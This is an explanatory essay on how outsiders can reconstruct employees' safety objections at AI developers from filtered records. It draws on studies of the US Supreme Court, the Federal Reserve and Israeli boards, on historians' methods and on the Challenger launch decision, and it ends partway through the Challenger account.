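# Reconstructing internal safety dissent at AI developers from incomplete records

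## What counts as internal safety dissent, and how is it recorded?

Internal safety dissent is a risk-based objection that someone inside an organisation makes to one of its specific decisions. At companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the decision is usually whether to train, release or pause a model. The companies announce these decisions and publish some of the test results behind them, but little of the argument over them. Journalists, courts and historians who want to know who opposed a release, and why, have to rely on fragmentary evidence, such as a message disclosed in a lawsuit, a resignation letter or someone's memory of a meeting.

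In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model and reports in its system card (the document a developer publishes at release to describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that it followed its safety process. A year later, a former employee tells a newspaper that colleagues objected to the release.

The two statements are compatible. A developer's safety framework is its own published set of rules on which risks require which safeguards, and who decides. A company can follow every one of those rules while some of its staff think the rules are too weak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance, whether a company does what its framework requires, from adequacy, whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risk. The company in the invented case made a claim about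 compliance, which the objectors may not have disputed.

### Dissent, acquiescence and their neighbours

The definition of safety dissent excludes critics outside the organisation, such as academics, and general opinions. An employee who thinks the whole industry moves too fast is dissenting only when she objects to a particular decision, such as releasing a certain model on a certain date. Scholars of workplace communication use a wider term. *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale* (Kassing, 1998) counts any expression of disagreement about an organisation's practices, policies and operations, which would include a complaint about office hours.

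Acquiescence means going along with a decision that one privately opposes. A person can dissent and then acquiesce, by arguing against a release on Monday and signing it off on Friday, and a reader who has only the signature will count her as a supporter. Management scholars often use the word more narrowly. Pinder and Harlos, in *Employee Silence*, apply it to people who have stopped expecting anything to change. In the broader sense, someone can acquiesce while still hoping for change, because she is saving her influence for a more important dispute.

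Doubt and dissent are harder to tell apart in writing than in person. "I'm not sure the tests cover this" may express real uncertainty, or it may be a firm objection that the writer softened to protect her standing. The second case is self-censorship, which means softening or withholding an objection because it is expected to harm the speaker or the organisation.

A request for delay counts as dissent only if risk is the reason for it. Two engineers may send the same one-line message asking to move a launch by two weeks, but if one wants to finish the safety tests and the other wants to repair the billing page, only the first is dissenting.

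Personal quarrels are the hardest cases to classify because motives mix. A researcher who lost computing time to a rival team may attack that team's launch out of resentment and still be right about the danger. The workable rule is to classify an objection by the reason the person gave at the time and treat the motive separately. The people who write the record may not follow that rule. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe managers who hear concern about a planned change and assume that the employee feels personally threatened by it or doesn't understand it. A manager's note that somebody "is being difficult about the launch" is therefore weak evidence that the dispute was personal.

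### Whether, who and why

Whether anyone objected, who did, and why they did are separate questions, and evidence that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

A single trustworthy piece of evidence can establish that somebody objected, and it need not come from the objector. An executive's message reading "I've heard the concerns, we ship Thursday" would be enough. Identifying the objectors requires evidence that links a person to the objection, such as a signature, a named vote or the testimony of someone who was in the room. Their reasons are harder still to establish, because a vote against release could reflect a fear of misuse or a belief that customers would dislike the product. People also revise their reasons once they know how things turned out, so a record made at the time of the decision is better evidence of those reasons than a later recollection.

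The former employee in the invented case has asserted only that colleagues objected. "Colleagues" could mean two people or twenty, and "objected" could mean anything from a memo to the chief executive to a grumble over lunch. Kassing sorts dissent by its audience: articulated dissent goes upward to people who can act on it, latent dissent goes sideways to co-workers, and displaced dissent goes to family and friends outside work. If the colleagues complained only to one another, the executives did not overrule anybody and may have believed in good faith that everyone agreed.

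### From a private objection to a public record

Before an outsider can read an objection, somebody has to think it, say it, write it down, keep the document and release it. Evidence can be lost at every stage. Filtering is any step at which someone leaves out, deletes, withholds or rewords evidence of an objection before outsiders see it.

Suppose that ten employees privately object to a release. All the numbers below are invented.

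| Stage | Objections left | Share that passes | What becomes of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking it | 10 | | |
| Saying it | 6 | 6 in 10 | Four people acquiesce in silence |
| Writing it down | 3 | 3 in 6 | Three objections survive only in the memory of those who heard them |
| Keeping the document | 2 | 2 in 3 | Someone deletes a message, or software does so on a schedule |
| Releasing it | 1 | 1 in 2 | One document stays in the company's files |

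Multiplying the shares of objections that pass each stage gives 6/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/10, so nine objections in ten never reach the public. Even so, no single stage looks like a cover-up, because at least half of the objections that reach it pass.

A reader who has only the one released document cannot work out how many people privately objected without knowing what share of objections was spoken, written down, kept and released. A second company might also leave a single document if two people privately objected, both spoke up, one wrote the objection down, and the company kept and released everything. Researchers have measured how much dissent was lost from the record at a few closed organizations that later opened their files. At AI developers, contracts and deletion practices affect this loss in ways that outsiders can only partly trace.

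The surviving document also isn't a random sample of the ten employees' objections. The employee who puts an objection in writing may be the most senior, the most careful, or already set on leaving. The person who releases it has reasons for choosing that document. If nine employees feared that criminals would misuse the model, but the tenth wrote the memo and worried mainly about a rushed testing schedule, outsiders will conclude that the dispute was about the schedule.

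How an objection can be recovered depends on the stage at which it was lost. A court can order a company to produce a document that it kept but did not release. Interviews can recover objections that people voiced but nobody wrote down, which is how the former employee's claim comes to light in the invented case. Only the four people who said nothing can report their unspoken objections, and by the time they do, they know how the release turned out. Unless one of them kept a diary, no record from the time can confirm their account.

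### Why people stay silent

The largest loss in the invented example occurs at the speaking stage, where four objections are never voiced and so never recorded. Three bodies of theory are relevant to this loss.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, use the title term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They treat it as a collective condition that rests on a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless, or both. This belief can spread whether or not anyone was ever punished. In their example, an employee misses an expected promotion soon after voicing dissent, colleagues connect the two events, and the story spreads until everyone believes that critics suffer. Managers may mistake the resulting silence for consensus, in which case minutes written in good faith can record general agreement that didn't exist.

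Direct evidence on how common this is comes from small studies. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise with their bosses a concern they thought important. Their most common reason was fear that others would see or label them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. About a third mentioned silence about how the organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues generally kept quiet about holes in the research process.

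The interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered after hearing what the study was about, so people with relevant experiences may be over-represented. None of them is known to have worked in AI. The 85% is the share of people who had *ever* kept quiet, not the share of concerns that go unspoken, so it can't replace the invented six in ten in the table above.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy member of an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Voice takes time and may bring reprisals, while everyone shares the benefit if it works, so one person acting alone often has little to gain. Milliken and colleagues note that later research in this tradition found that dissatisfied employees often choose something other than voice. A departure is a public event with a date but usually no stated reason,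 while employees who use voice give their reasons where outsiders cannot see them.

Timur Kuran, also an economist, worked out what happens when people's willingness to speak depends on how many others they expect to speak. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why revolutions such as the one in Iran in 1978–79 surprised even the people who led them. In his model each person has a private preference *x*, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference *y*, which is the position she conveys to others. Preference falsification is conveying a *y* that differs from *x*. Both run from 0, full support for those in charge, to 1, full support for the opposition. The person picks the *y* that maximises

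V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

where R is the value of the reputation that her public position earns and N is the value of integrity. R rises with the share of others who publicly take the same side, and N falls as the gap between *x* and *y* widens.

Simple invented functions can illustrate the result for a model release, with 0 as "release" and 1 as "do not release". Suppose an employee's reputational benefit from taking a side is a fixed amount, the same for both sides, plus the share of colleagues she expects to take that side. Her benefit from integrity is 1 minus the gap between her private position *x* and her public position *y*. If she expects a share S of her colleagues to object, then, leaving out the fixed amount, backing the release is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) to her and objecting is worth S + x. She objects when x is greater than 1 − S. An employee with fairly strong private opposition,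 x = 0.7, will therefore back the release if she expects 20% of her colleagues to object and speak against it if she expects 40%, even though her opinion is the same in both cases.

A meeting without objections can therefore hide considerable opposition, and a small event can bring much of it out at once. Kuran warns that once hidden opposition is in the open, the outcome looks inevitable, and historians overestimate what the participants could have known beforehand. Accounts that former employees give after a public crisis carry the same risk.

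Kuran's model fits a company imperfectly. It leaves out how much a person cares about the outcome itself, because one citizen among millions hardly affects it. But a member of a five-person committee may well change the decision, and hoping to do so is a reason to speak that the model omits.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear and futility. In *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) distinguish silence out of resignation, silence out of self-protection, and "prosocial" silence, which serves colleagues or the organisation, as when a researcher keeps a confidence. They propose that observers misread the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech. This claim is theoretical, but it is plausible here because silence gives observers very little evidence of a person's motives, and someone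 who says nothing may simply agree with the decision.

### Where objections arise, and the sources for them

Objections at an AI developer can arise at several levels. Research teams build and test the models. A safety advisory group, where a company has one, reviews the results and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. Executives make decisions under the board's oversight. Some companies have further bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Homewood and colleagues name both as possible recipients of compliance findings.

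Knowledge of a risk tends to start at the bottom of this structure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes as much in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, where her design for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government expects the technical teams who work directly with the models to know first and then pass the information upward. Somebody summarises it at every level, so a tester's complaint that an evaluation is broken may reach the board as a line about "remaining uncertainties". The board may then approve the release unanimously without having heard an objection.

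Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a formal dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for the objector to preserve anonymity. Such a channel would leave good evidence of the objection and its grounds, but would deliberately hide the objector's identity.

The sources available to an outsider fall into six types:

- Internal messages, including emails, chats and comments on shared documents. They date from the time of the decision and often give names and blunt reasons. Outsiders usually need a lawsuit or a leak to see them, and may get one message without the conversation around it.
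- Minutes of committees and boards. They fix the date, the people present and the decision. Whoever drafts them chooses how much of the argument to keep.
- Sworn testimony. Witnesses face penalties for lying, and lawyers can press them on names and reasons. They answer from memory, sometimes years later, and only what someone asks.
- Interviews with journalists or researchers. These can reach objections that nobody wrote down, and acquiescence too. They depend on memory and on who is willing to talk.
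- Letters, such as resignation letters and open letters. They attach reasons to a date and often to a name, but their authors write them for an audience.
- Company reports, including system cards and safety frameworks. They set out the process that the company says it follows. The company decides whether to mention disagreement at all.

When a company grants a reviewer inside access, the reviewer can combine several kinds of evidence. Homewood and colleagues list internal reports, staff interviews and codebases among the material for a compliance review. They cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to upper management, but warn that staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers too.

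Interviews are least reliable for objections voiced to co-workers, which may be the kind the former employee in the invented case had in mind. *Accuracy, coherence, and discrepancy in self- and other-reports* (2013) drew on questionnaires from 291 people in three equal groups, who reported on dissent as dissenters, workplace colleagues or people outside the organisation. Reports of dissent voiced to co-workers were the most discrepant. Some forms of closeness to the dissenter reduced the discrepancy for objections made to superiors, but not for those made among colleagues. A reporter who hears that "colleagues objected" would do well to ask whom they told and whether anyone above them replied.

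## How much disagreement do closed bodies hide?

Researchers have compared a few closed bodies' records of their private disagreements with their formal decisions, mainly at the US Supreme Court, the US central bank and eleven Israeli companies. These comparisons measure how often members disagreed in private but left the disagreement out of the formal result. They can't detect objections that members kept even from colleagues, so they would miss the four silent employees in the invented example.

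### The Supreme Court's docket books

After hearing a case, the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss it and vote in a private meeting called the conference. One of them then drafts the majority opinion, and any justice can change sides until the Court announces its decision. The public sees only the final votes. Some justices recorded the conference votes in docket books, which Urofsky's (2015) *Introduction* to a journal issue on the Court's history describes as little notebooks with small locks.

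Scholars had long held that U.S. Supreme Court justices in the 19th and early 20th centuries followed a norm of consensus, publishing unanimous opinions even when they disagreed in private. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001) objected in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court* that nobody had systematic evidence for this. Justices who simply agreed would have published unanimous opinions too. They therefore checked the docket books of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888, for cases that split the justices in conference but ended in unanimous decisions, since there should have been some if the norm existed.

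*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), a study of the US central bank, cites a finding from a court where the dissent rate was 40% in conference and 9% in the published decisions. If every case with a published dissent had also split the conference, 31 of every 40 split cases, or more than three-quarters, were published as unanimous.

Some of those changes may not have been acquiescence, since the majority's draft may have persuaded justices who had first voted the other way. Vote counts alone can't separate persuasion from giving way. In *Unanimity and Disagreement on the Supreme Court*, Sunstein (2014) infers that public unanimity reflected a norm of consensus rather than real agreement, because it ended so abruptly. From 1801 to 1940, justices dissented in 8.4% of cases. Dissents became routine from 1941, during a relatively quiet period for the Court and after President Roosevelt had appointed most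 of its members.

Sunstein attributes the change in significant part to Harlan Fiske Stone, who became chief justice in 1941 and often dissented himself. The legal scholar Cushman, in *The Hughes Court Docket Books*, found that the justices who joined the Court in 1937–40 had already contributed by rejecting the custom of deferring to conference majorities. On either account, new people and new habits made public a kind of disagreement that earlier justices had kept private.

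### Who gave way

Until 2014, the Court restricted access to its docket books from the 1920s and 1930s. Cushman's *Inside the Taft Court* then used the books of two justices, Pierce Butler and Stone, to examine 117 major cases from William Howard Taft's years as chief justice. When justices changed position after the conference, by far the most common move was from a dissent or a pass to a vote with the majority. James Clark McReynolds, who was famous for his bad temper, joined major decisions he had declined to support in conference more often than any other justice.

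McReynolds often gave way in the following decade too. Cushman (2016), in *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court*, studied 62 major decisions from the 1934–36 terms and found that McReynolds and Butler acquiesced most often, although both had a reputation as the Court's most stubborn conservatives. A justice's published dissents are evidently a poor guide to how often he disagreed.

Giving way also distorted the record of the justices' views. According to Cushman, the published opinions make Taft, McReynolds and Oliver Wendell Holmes look more favourable to civil rights and civil liberties than their conference votes do. A historian who knew that some dissents were missing, but treated the published votes as a fair sample of the justices' views, would overestimate all three men's support for these rights and liberties.

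For other justices, the error could go in the opposite direction. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Court upheld a woman's conviction for helping to organise a communist party. Louis Brandeis was at first inclined to dissent but instead filed a concurrence, a separate opinion that accepts the result for different reasons. His recorded vote therefore looks less protective of free speech than his initial position. Correcting the error requires knowing which justices gave way and on what subject, as well as how many did.

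In 1923 the Court struck down a minimum wage law for women in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*. The docket books also show that by 1925 five of the nine sitting justices privately thought that decision wrong, but four of the five continued to follow it because they felt bound by precedent. People can acquiesce out of principle as well as fear or resignation, and their votes don't show which.

Private records can also weaken a suspicion of hidden disagreement. Commentators had often claimed that Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes switched sides to turn 5–4 decisions into more respectable 6–3 ones. Cushman found little support for the claim in the sources best able to confirm or refute it.

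Cushman chose cases that scholars regard as important, and justices may have behaved differently in routine ones. The surviving notes also vary in detail and legibility. Butler often recorded his colleagues' remarks in conference clearly and at length, but Stone's handwriting is often hard to read, so the votes are better documented than the reasons for them.

### Speech and votes at the Federal Reserve

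The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rate policy for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Nineteen officials take part in its meetings, but only twelve vote at any one time. Between 1989 and 1997, the period Meade studied, Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other officials gave their opinions, and the voting members then voted. Staff transcripts preserve the discussion almost word for word, so Meade could compare what officials said about the proposal with how they voted.

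Voters spoke against Greenspan's proposed rate on 11.8% of the 728 occasions when they expressed a preference about it. They cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. Officials without a vote spoke against the proposal on 19.3% of 477 occasions.

These are corrected figures. Meade originally reported 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, and revised both after two other economists pointed out an error. An archived abstract of *The FOMC* still gives the old figure of about 30%. The correction reduces the ratio of spoken to formal disagreement among voters from 3.7 to 1.6. The corrected figures still support Meade's conclusion that officials disagreed more in discussion than in their votes, but the gap is much smaller.

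The two percentages also don't measure quite the same thing. The formal vote covered both the interest rate and the "bias", an indication of which way the committee was leaning for its next move. The 11.8% doesn't count objections to the bias alone. Voters objected to Greenspan's proposed bias 19.1% of the time.

Meade suggests several reasons why officials might speak against a proposal and then vote for it. The difference of opinion may have been too small to justify a formal dissent. Officials may have feared that many dissents would weaken the institution, or felt that they should support the chairman, who had to defend the decision before Congress. Some may have been trying to influence a later decision. Laurence Meyer, a former member of the committee, recalled in his memoir that he was often preparing his colleagues for the next meeting when he seemed to be discussing the current one.

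Transcripts can also help explain why officials disagreed, which a list of votes doesn't show. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) hand-coded individual officials' policy preferences from the 1966–90 transcripts to study why they differed. A column from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI traces officials' preferences in historical transcripts to different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy, rather than to disputes over data.

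### What changed when members expected publication

Federal Reserve staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes. Members believed the staff destroyed the recordings afterwards. The staff did reuse the tapes, but they first typed up the discussion and kept a copy without telling the members. Most members learned of these transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too.

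Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The tapes happened to make his prediction testable, because transcripts exist both from years when members thought they were speaking privately and from years when they knew they weren't.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that Federal Reserve policymakers became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Their formal votes did not change. Meade and Stasavage had expected this, since the Federal Reserve published the votes throughout the period and members had no new reason to alter them.

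Their results also suggest that members became less likely to speak against a proposal and then vote for it. The gap between what members said and how they voted narrowed after 1993 because they voiced fewer objections. Anyone who uses that gap to measure hidden dissent could therefore mistake the change for greater candor.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same event using software that sorts the words of a transcript into topics. They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 over the four years before and after the change. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited more numbers. They describe a shift toward longer, scripted and more technical contributions, with less back-and-forth.

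They are more cautious about dissent itself. They used the topics each member discussed to estimate the probability that the member had voiced no dissent, and found no significant change in the average after 1993. But newer members became more conformist relative to veterans. For a member with 20 years' less experience in the Federal Reserve, the probability of voicing no dissent rose, relative to the more experienced member's, by about 3.5% of the earlier average. When they repeated this comparison with Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure of dissent, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

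Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their methods. Hansen and colleagues object that a simple before-and-after comparison, such as Meade and Stasavage's, may reflect other changes in the period rather than the effects of publication. They instead compare newer members with veterans in the same meetings, which removes whatever affected everyone equally but also discards any drop in dissent that was the same for all members. The evidence for a change in speaking style also has a weakness, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and its editors may have removed brief interjections. Even so, the change in speaking style is the best-supported result, and the fall in dissent is less certain.

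The expectation of publication also had benefits. Newer members brought more data to the economic discussion and raised a wider range of topics, and in later meetings Greenspan and the rest of the committee took up more of those topics. Someone reconstructing an argument from the post-1993 transcripts will find better-prepared positions but fewer of the questions and half-formed doubts that preceded them.

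Even the earlier transcripts are incomplete. Meyer recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor privately in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. An objection raised and settled in one of those visits may never have reached the committee.

### Inside company boardrooms

A company board is more like an AI developer's leadership than a court is, but researchers can rarely read board minutes. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, working paper 2011, journal version 2013) uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. The minutes cover 402 board and committee meetings, from one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and include what each participant said.

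The boards rejected or partly rejected the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of votes. Averaged across the companies, 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. But directors commonly disagreed before the vote, and in many cases those who still held the minority opinion voted with the majority. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach coded dissent only at the voting stage, so they give no percentage for the earlier disagreement and no hidden-dissent rate to compare with the Supreme Court's.

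In one example, the boards of two companies each thought their chief executive's proposed budget needed substantial cuts. The first board insisted on a new budget. The second approved the budget after its chief executive said he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence. Someone who saw only the second board's resolution would find no sign that the directors had wanted cuts.

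Some important decisions never came to a vote. One company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the board informed of his negotiations, chose the new partner himself and reported the choice as an update. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

The study also compares its findings directly with what the public knew. Four of the companies replaced, or were replacing, their chief executive during the year. At least two of those departures could have appeared voluntary but were forced, which the researchers established partly through short interviews with directors. One company publicly thanked its departing chief executive, who had found another job after directors told him more than once that they no longer thought him right for the post.

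The sample is small, and all the companies come from one country. Most were wholly state-owned, and ministers appointed their directors, who received only small fees for attending. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with a financial stake to be more active. The minutes also omit conversations outside the boardroom unless someone mentioned them in a meeting.

### Can these rates apply to AI developers?

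| Body and period | Private record | Disagreement in private | Disagreement in the formal result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court under Waite, 1874–88 | Waite's docket books | 40% (conference votes) | 9% (published decisions) | Some justices may have changed their minds |
| Supreme Court under Taft, 1922–29 terms | Docket books of Butler and Stone, 117 major cases | Justices dissented or passed in conference | Many of them joined the majority | Major cases only |
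| Supreme Court under Hughes, 1934–36 terms | Justices' docket books, 62 major cases | Justices voted against the majority in conference | Many of them joined the majority | Major cases only |
| FOMC, 1989–97 | Meeting transcripts | 11.8% of voters' stated preferences on the interest rate; 19.3% of non-voters' | 7.5% of votes | The vote also covered the bias |
| Eleven Israeli companies, one year each, 2007–09 | Detailed minutes | Common before the vote, but not counted | 3.3% of votes not unanimous | Mostly state-owned companies |

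The Supreme Court percentages in the table are rates per case, where a single dissenter is enough to make a case count, while the FOMC percentages are rates per official. If each of nine justices dissented in 5.5% of cases, independently of the others, at least one would dissent in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.945⁹). Real justices don't vote independently, but the calculation shows that a court with a 40% rate per case might not be more divided than a committee whose members each dissent 12% of the time.

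Such ratios of private to public dissent can't be used as multipliers to estimate how many employees opposed a model's release. If three were known to have objected, the Waite Court's ratio of about 4.4 would give a total of 13, while the FOMC's ratio of 1.6 would give five. Neither estimate is meaningful, because the Waite ratio compares numbers of cases, not numbers of people, and the FOMC ratio reflects one committee's customs under one chairman. If no objector were known, both methods would give zero, however many people had objected in private.

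The original studies also relied on conditions that a decision at an AI developer may not meet. Researchers knew who sat on the Court, the FOMC and the boards, so they knew how many people could have objected. At a developer, dozens of people may work on a model, and it may be unclear whose opinion counted towards the decision to release it. Members of the three bodies also voted on a definite question. If an executive decides after taking advice, there is no formal count to compare with the private one, much as when the Israeli chief executive chose his company's new partner. Finally, the three bodies' records survived, whereas a developer may discuss the decision in chat messages that nobody keeps.

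One reason to expect more hidden dissent at an AI developer is that an employee who objects to a release may have much more to lose than the justices or the Israeli directors did. Supreme Court justices have life tenure, and the directors' reappointment did not in practice depend on their performance. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought that a young official with a career to make and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition". But the FOMC's non-voters spoke against the chairman's proposals more often than its voters did, so people without a formal say aren't always quieter. The studies don't show which influence would be stronger inside an AI developer.

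The pattern in these three settings applies to AI developers better than the numbers do. In all three, people disagreed in private and then supported the formal result, so a unanimous decision by an AI developer's board or safety committee is weak evidence that everyone on it agreed. It isn't evidence of hidden opposition either. To draw conclusions from the absence of an objection, researchers also need to know who could have spoken and whether a record would have survived.

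To measure how often staff at a particular developer disagreed with its release decisions, researchers would need a list of those decisions, including the uncontroversial ones, with the people consulted on each and what they said at the time. Leaks and lawsuits tend to concern decisions that went badly or caused a quarrel, so a rate calculated from those alone would probably be too high.

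## How do historians read filtered records?

The studies of the Supreme Court, the Federal Reserve and the Israeli boards compared each formal decision with a private record of the argument behind it. Historians often have no second record. They may have one letter, or a file that one side kept, and have to work out from it what somebody left out.

Historians begin with source criticism, a set of questions about how a document came to exist and how it survived. One example is a fax sent on the night of 27 January 1986 by Morton Thiokol, which built the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. The fax recommended launching the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. The facts in the table come mainly from the official inquiry's findings, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission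 on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

| Question | Answer for the fax | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed it | It gives the company's position, which may differ from its engineers' |
| For whom? | NASA managers, one of whom had asked for the recommendation in writing | Kilminster knew that the customer would keep it |
| When? | About 11:45 p.m., half an hour after a long conference call ended | It dates from the time of the decision, but from after the argument |
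| What did the makers stand to gain? | NASA was a major customer, and its managers had disputed Thiokol's earlier advice | The fax may give the reasons that NASA was most likely to accept |
| Who kept it? | Copies went to two NASA centres, and the inquiry's evidence went to the National Archives | Official paper survived, while nobody made a record of some of the talk |
| Who released it? | The inquiry printed it in its report | The public saw it beside the testimony that the inquiry had chosen to print |

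These answers give a historian reasons to look for an earlier recommendation and to ask the engineers for their own account, but they don't show what happened on the call.

### Silences, slips and filing habits

The invented example of ten objections ended when a document became public, but evidence can still disappear after that.

 

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot wrote about both kinds of loss in *Silencing the Past* (1995). In a passage quoted in Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020), he lists four moments when silences enter history: when people make the sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered.

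Trouillot's example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born officer in the Haitian Revolution. His rival Henry Christophe had him killed, later became king, and built a palace called Sans-Souci near where Sans Souci died. Many historians traced the palace's name to a Prussian king's residence at Potsdam and paid the man little attention. Documents that mention Sans Souci survived, so the silence about him came largely from the people who retold the story.

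Reading against the grain means looking for what a document reveals despite its author's purpose. Kilminster presented a case for launching, but in it he conceded that the cold was a concern and that the data were inconclusive. A manager has little reason to mention a weakness in his own recommendation unless somebody has already raised it, so the concession suggests an earlier objection. It doesn't identify the objectors or show how hard they argued.

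Ann Laura Stoler, in *Colonial Archives and the Arts of Governance*, objected that scholars were mining colonial files for content and paying too little attention to their form and placement. She proposed reading along the grain, which means trying to explain the archive itself, including what its keepers thought worth recording and what categories they used. Her work on the Dutch East Indies includes what *Colonial Legacy in South East Asia* (2012) describes as "non-events", possibilities that officials debated at length but that never happened. Those debates are good evidence of what the administration feared.

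The same way of reading helps with dissent, because an outsider can be alarmed by an organisation's stock phrases that meant little to the people who wrote them, or can miss a serious dispute described in bland terms.

### Kremlinology

Western analysts of the Soviet Union had to work from texts the leadership controlled. The American Interest's *Why We Need Kremlinology Again* (2016) defines Kremlinology as the formal study of hard facts in a closed society, such as appointments, decrees and official speeches, and acknowledges that many people ridicule it as reading tea leaves. Analysts looked for factional conflict in the order of names on a list, in missing names or titles, and in small changes of wording.

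Rank order was the best-known clue. In April 1966, party leader Leonid Brezhnev read out the names of the new 11-man Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in non-alphabetical order. Such lists had seemed invaluable under Stalin, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Russian Seniorities Studied*, but by 1966 observers were warning against giving them too much weight.

In *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, an article for a CIA journal, Myron Rush explained why wording might carry such messages. Soviet leaders could not campaign openly against one another, so they used coded language to tell lower officials whom to support. His main example began in November 1955, when Soviet newspapers printed a telegram from a New Zealand official that addressed Nikita Khrushchev, the "first secretary", as "general secretary", which had been Stalin's title.

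Rush suspected that Khrushchev was trying to gain Stalin's powers. If so, he reasoned, Stalin's title must have been a sensitive subject since Stalin's death in 1953. When he checked, he found that Stalin's obituaries had left the title out and that Soviet newspapers had not printed it in the two and a half years before the telegram. He also found that in May 1955 *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had begun to capitalise the first letter of Khrushchev's title.

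Rush thought later events, including Khrushchev's appointment as premier in 1958, largely confirmed his interpretation. Those events confirm that Khrushchev was gaining power, but not that anyone capitalised a letter to signal it. Rush's search is better evidence because he worked out roughly what he should find before he looked, and he accepted that finding nothing would have counted against his interpretation.

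Soviet archives later let historians check some inferences more strictly. In June 1953 Lavrenty Beria, head of the security police, was absent when the other leaders went to the opera, the kind of clue that Rush says even journalists at a morning newspaper would notice. The natural inference was that Beria had fallen from power. The government announced his fall in July, and party records opened decades later confirmed that his colleagues had arrested him the day before the performance.

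The archives gave less support to the theory that a moderate faction around Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief, resisted Stalin's harder line in the 1930s. Many Western historians had inferred this from policy shifts, published speeches and émigré reports, but the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who studied the Politburo's files after they opened, found no evidence of such a faction. The theory didn't rest on published wording alone, so its failure isn't purely a failure of Kremlinology. But it claimed far more than the inference about Beria, which was only that one man had lost his place, something an empty seat can show. To establish that a faction existed, historians need evidence of what several people believed and whether they acted together.

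Applying the method to a company is riskier still, because a company may drop a name from a web page through carelessness, whereas *Pravda*'s editors handled leaders' titles with great care.

### Who objected to the *Challenger* launch

The *Challenger* record is unusually full because the Rogers Commission, like a court, could make people testify and hand over documents. Historians can use it to reconstruct one objection in detail and see where it stopped.

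Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. On the afternoon of 27 January, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's Utah plant, learned that the launch site in Florida would be unusually cold and called engineers together. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly.

At about 5:15 p.m. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, phoned a NASA manager there to pass on the engineers' concerns. A conference call followed at 5:45 p.m. Two managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, understood the call differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions.

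A second conference call at 8:45 p.m. removed the ambiguity. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to confer, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour.

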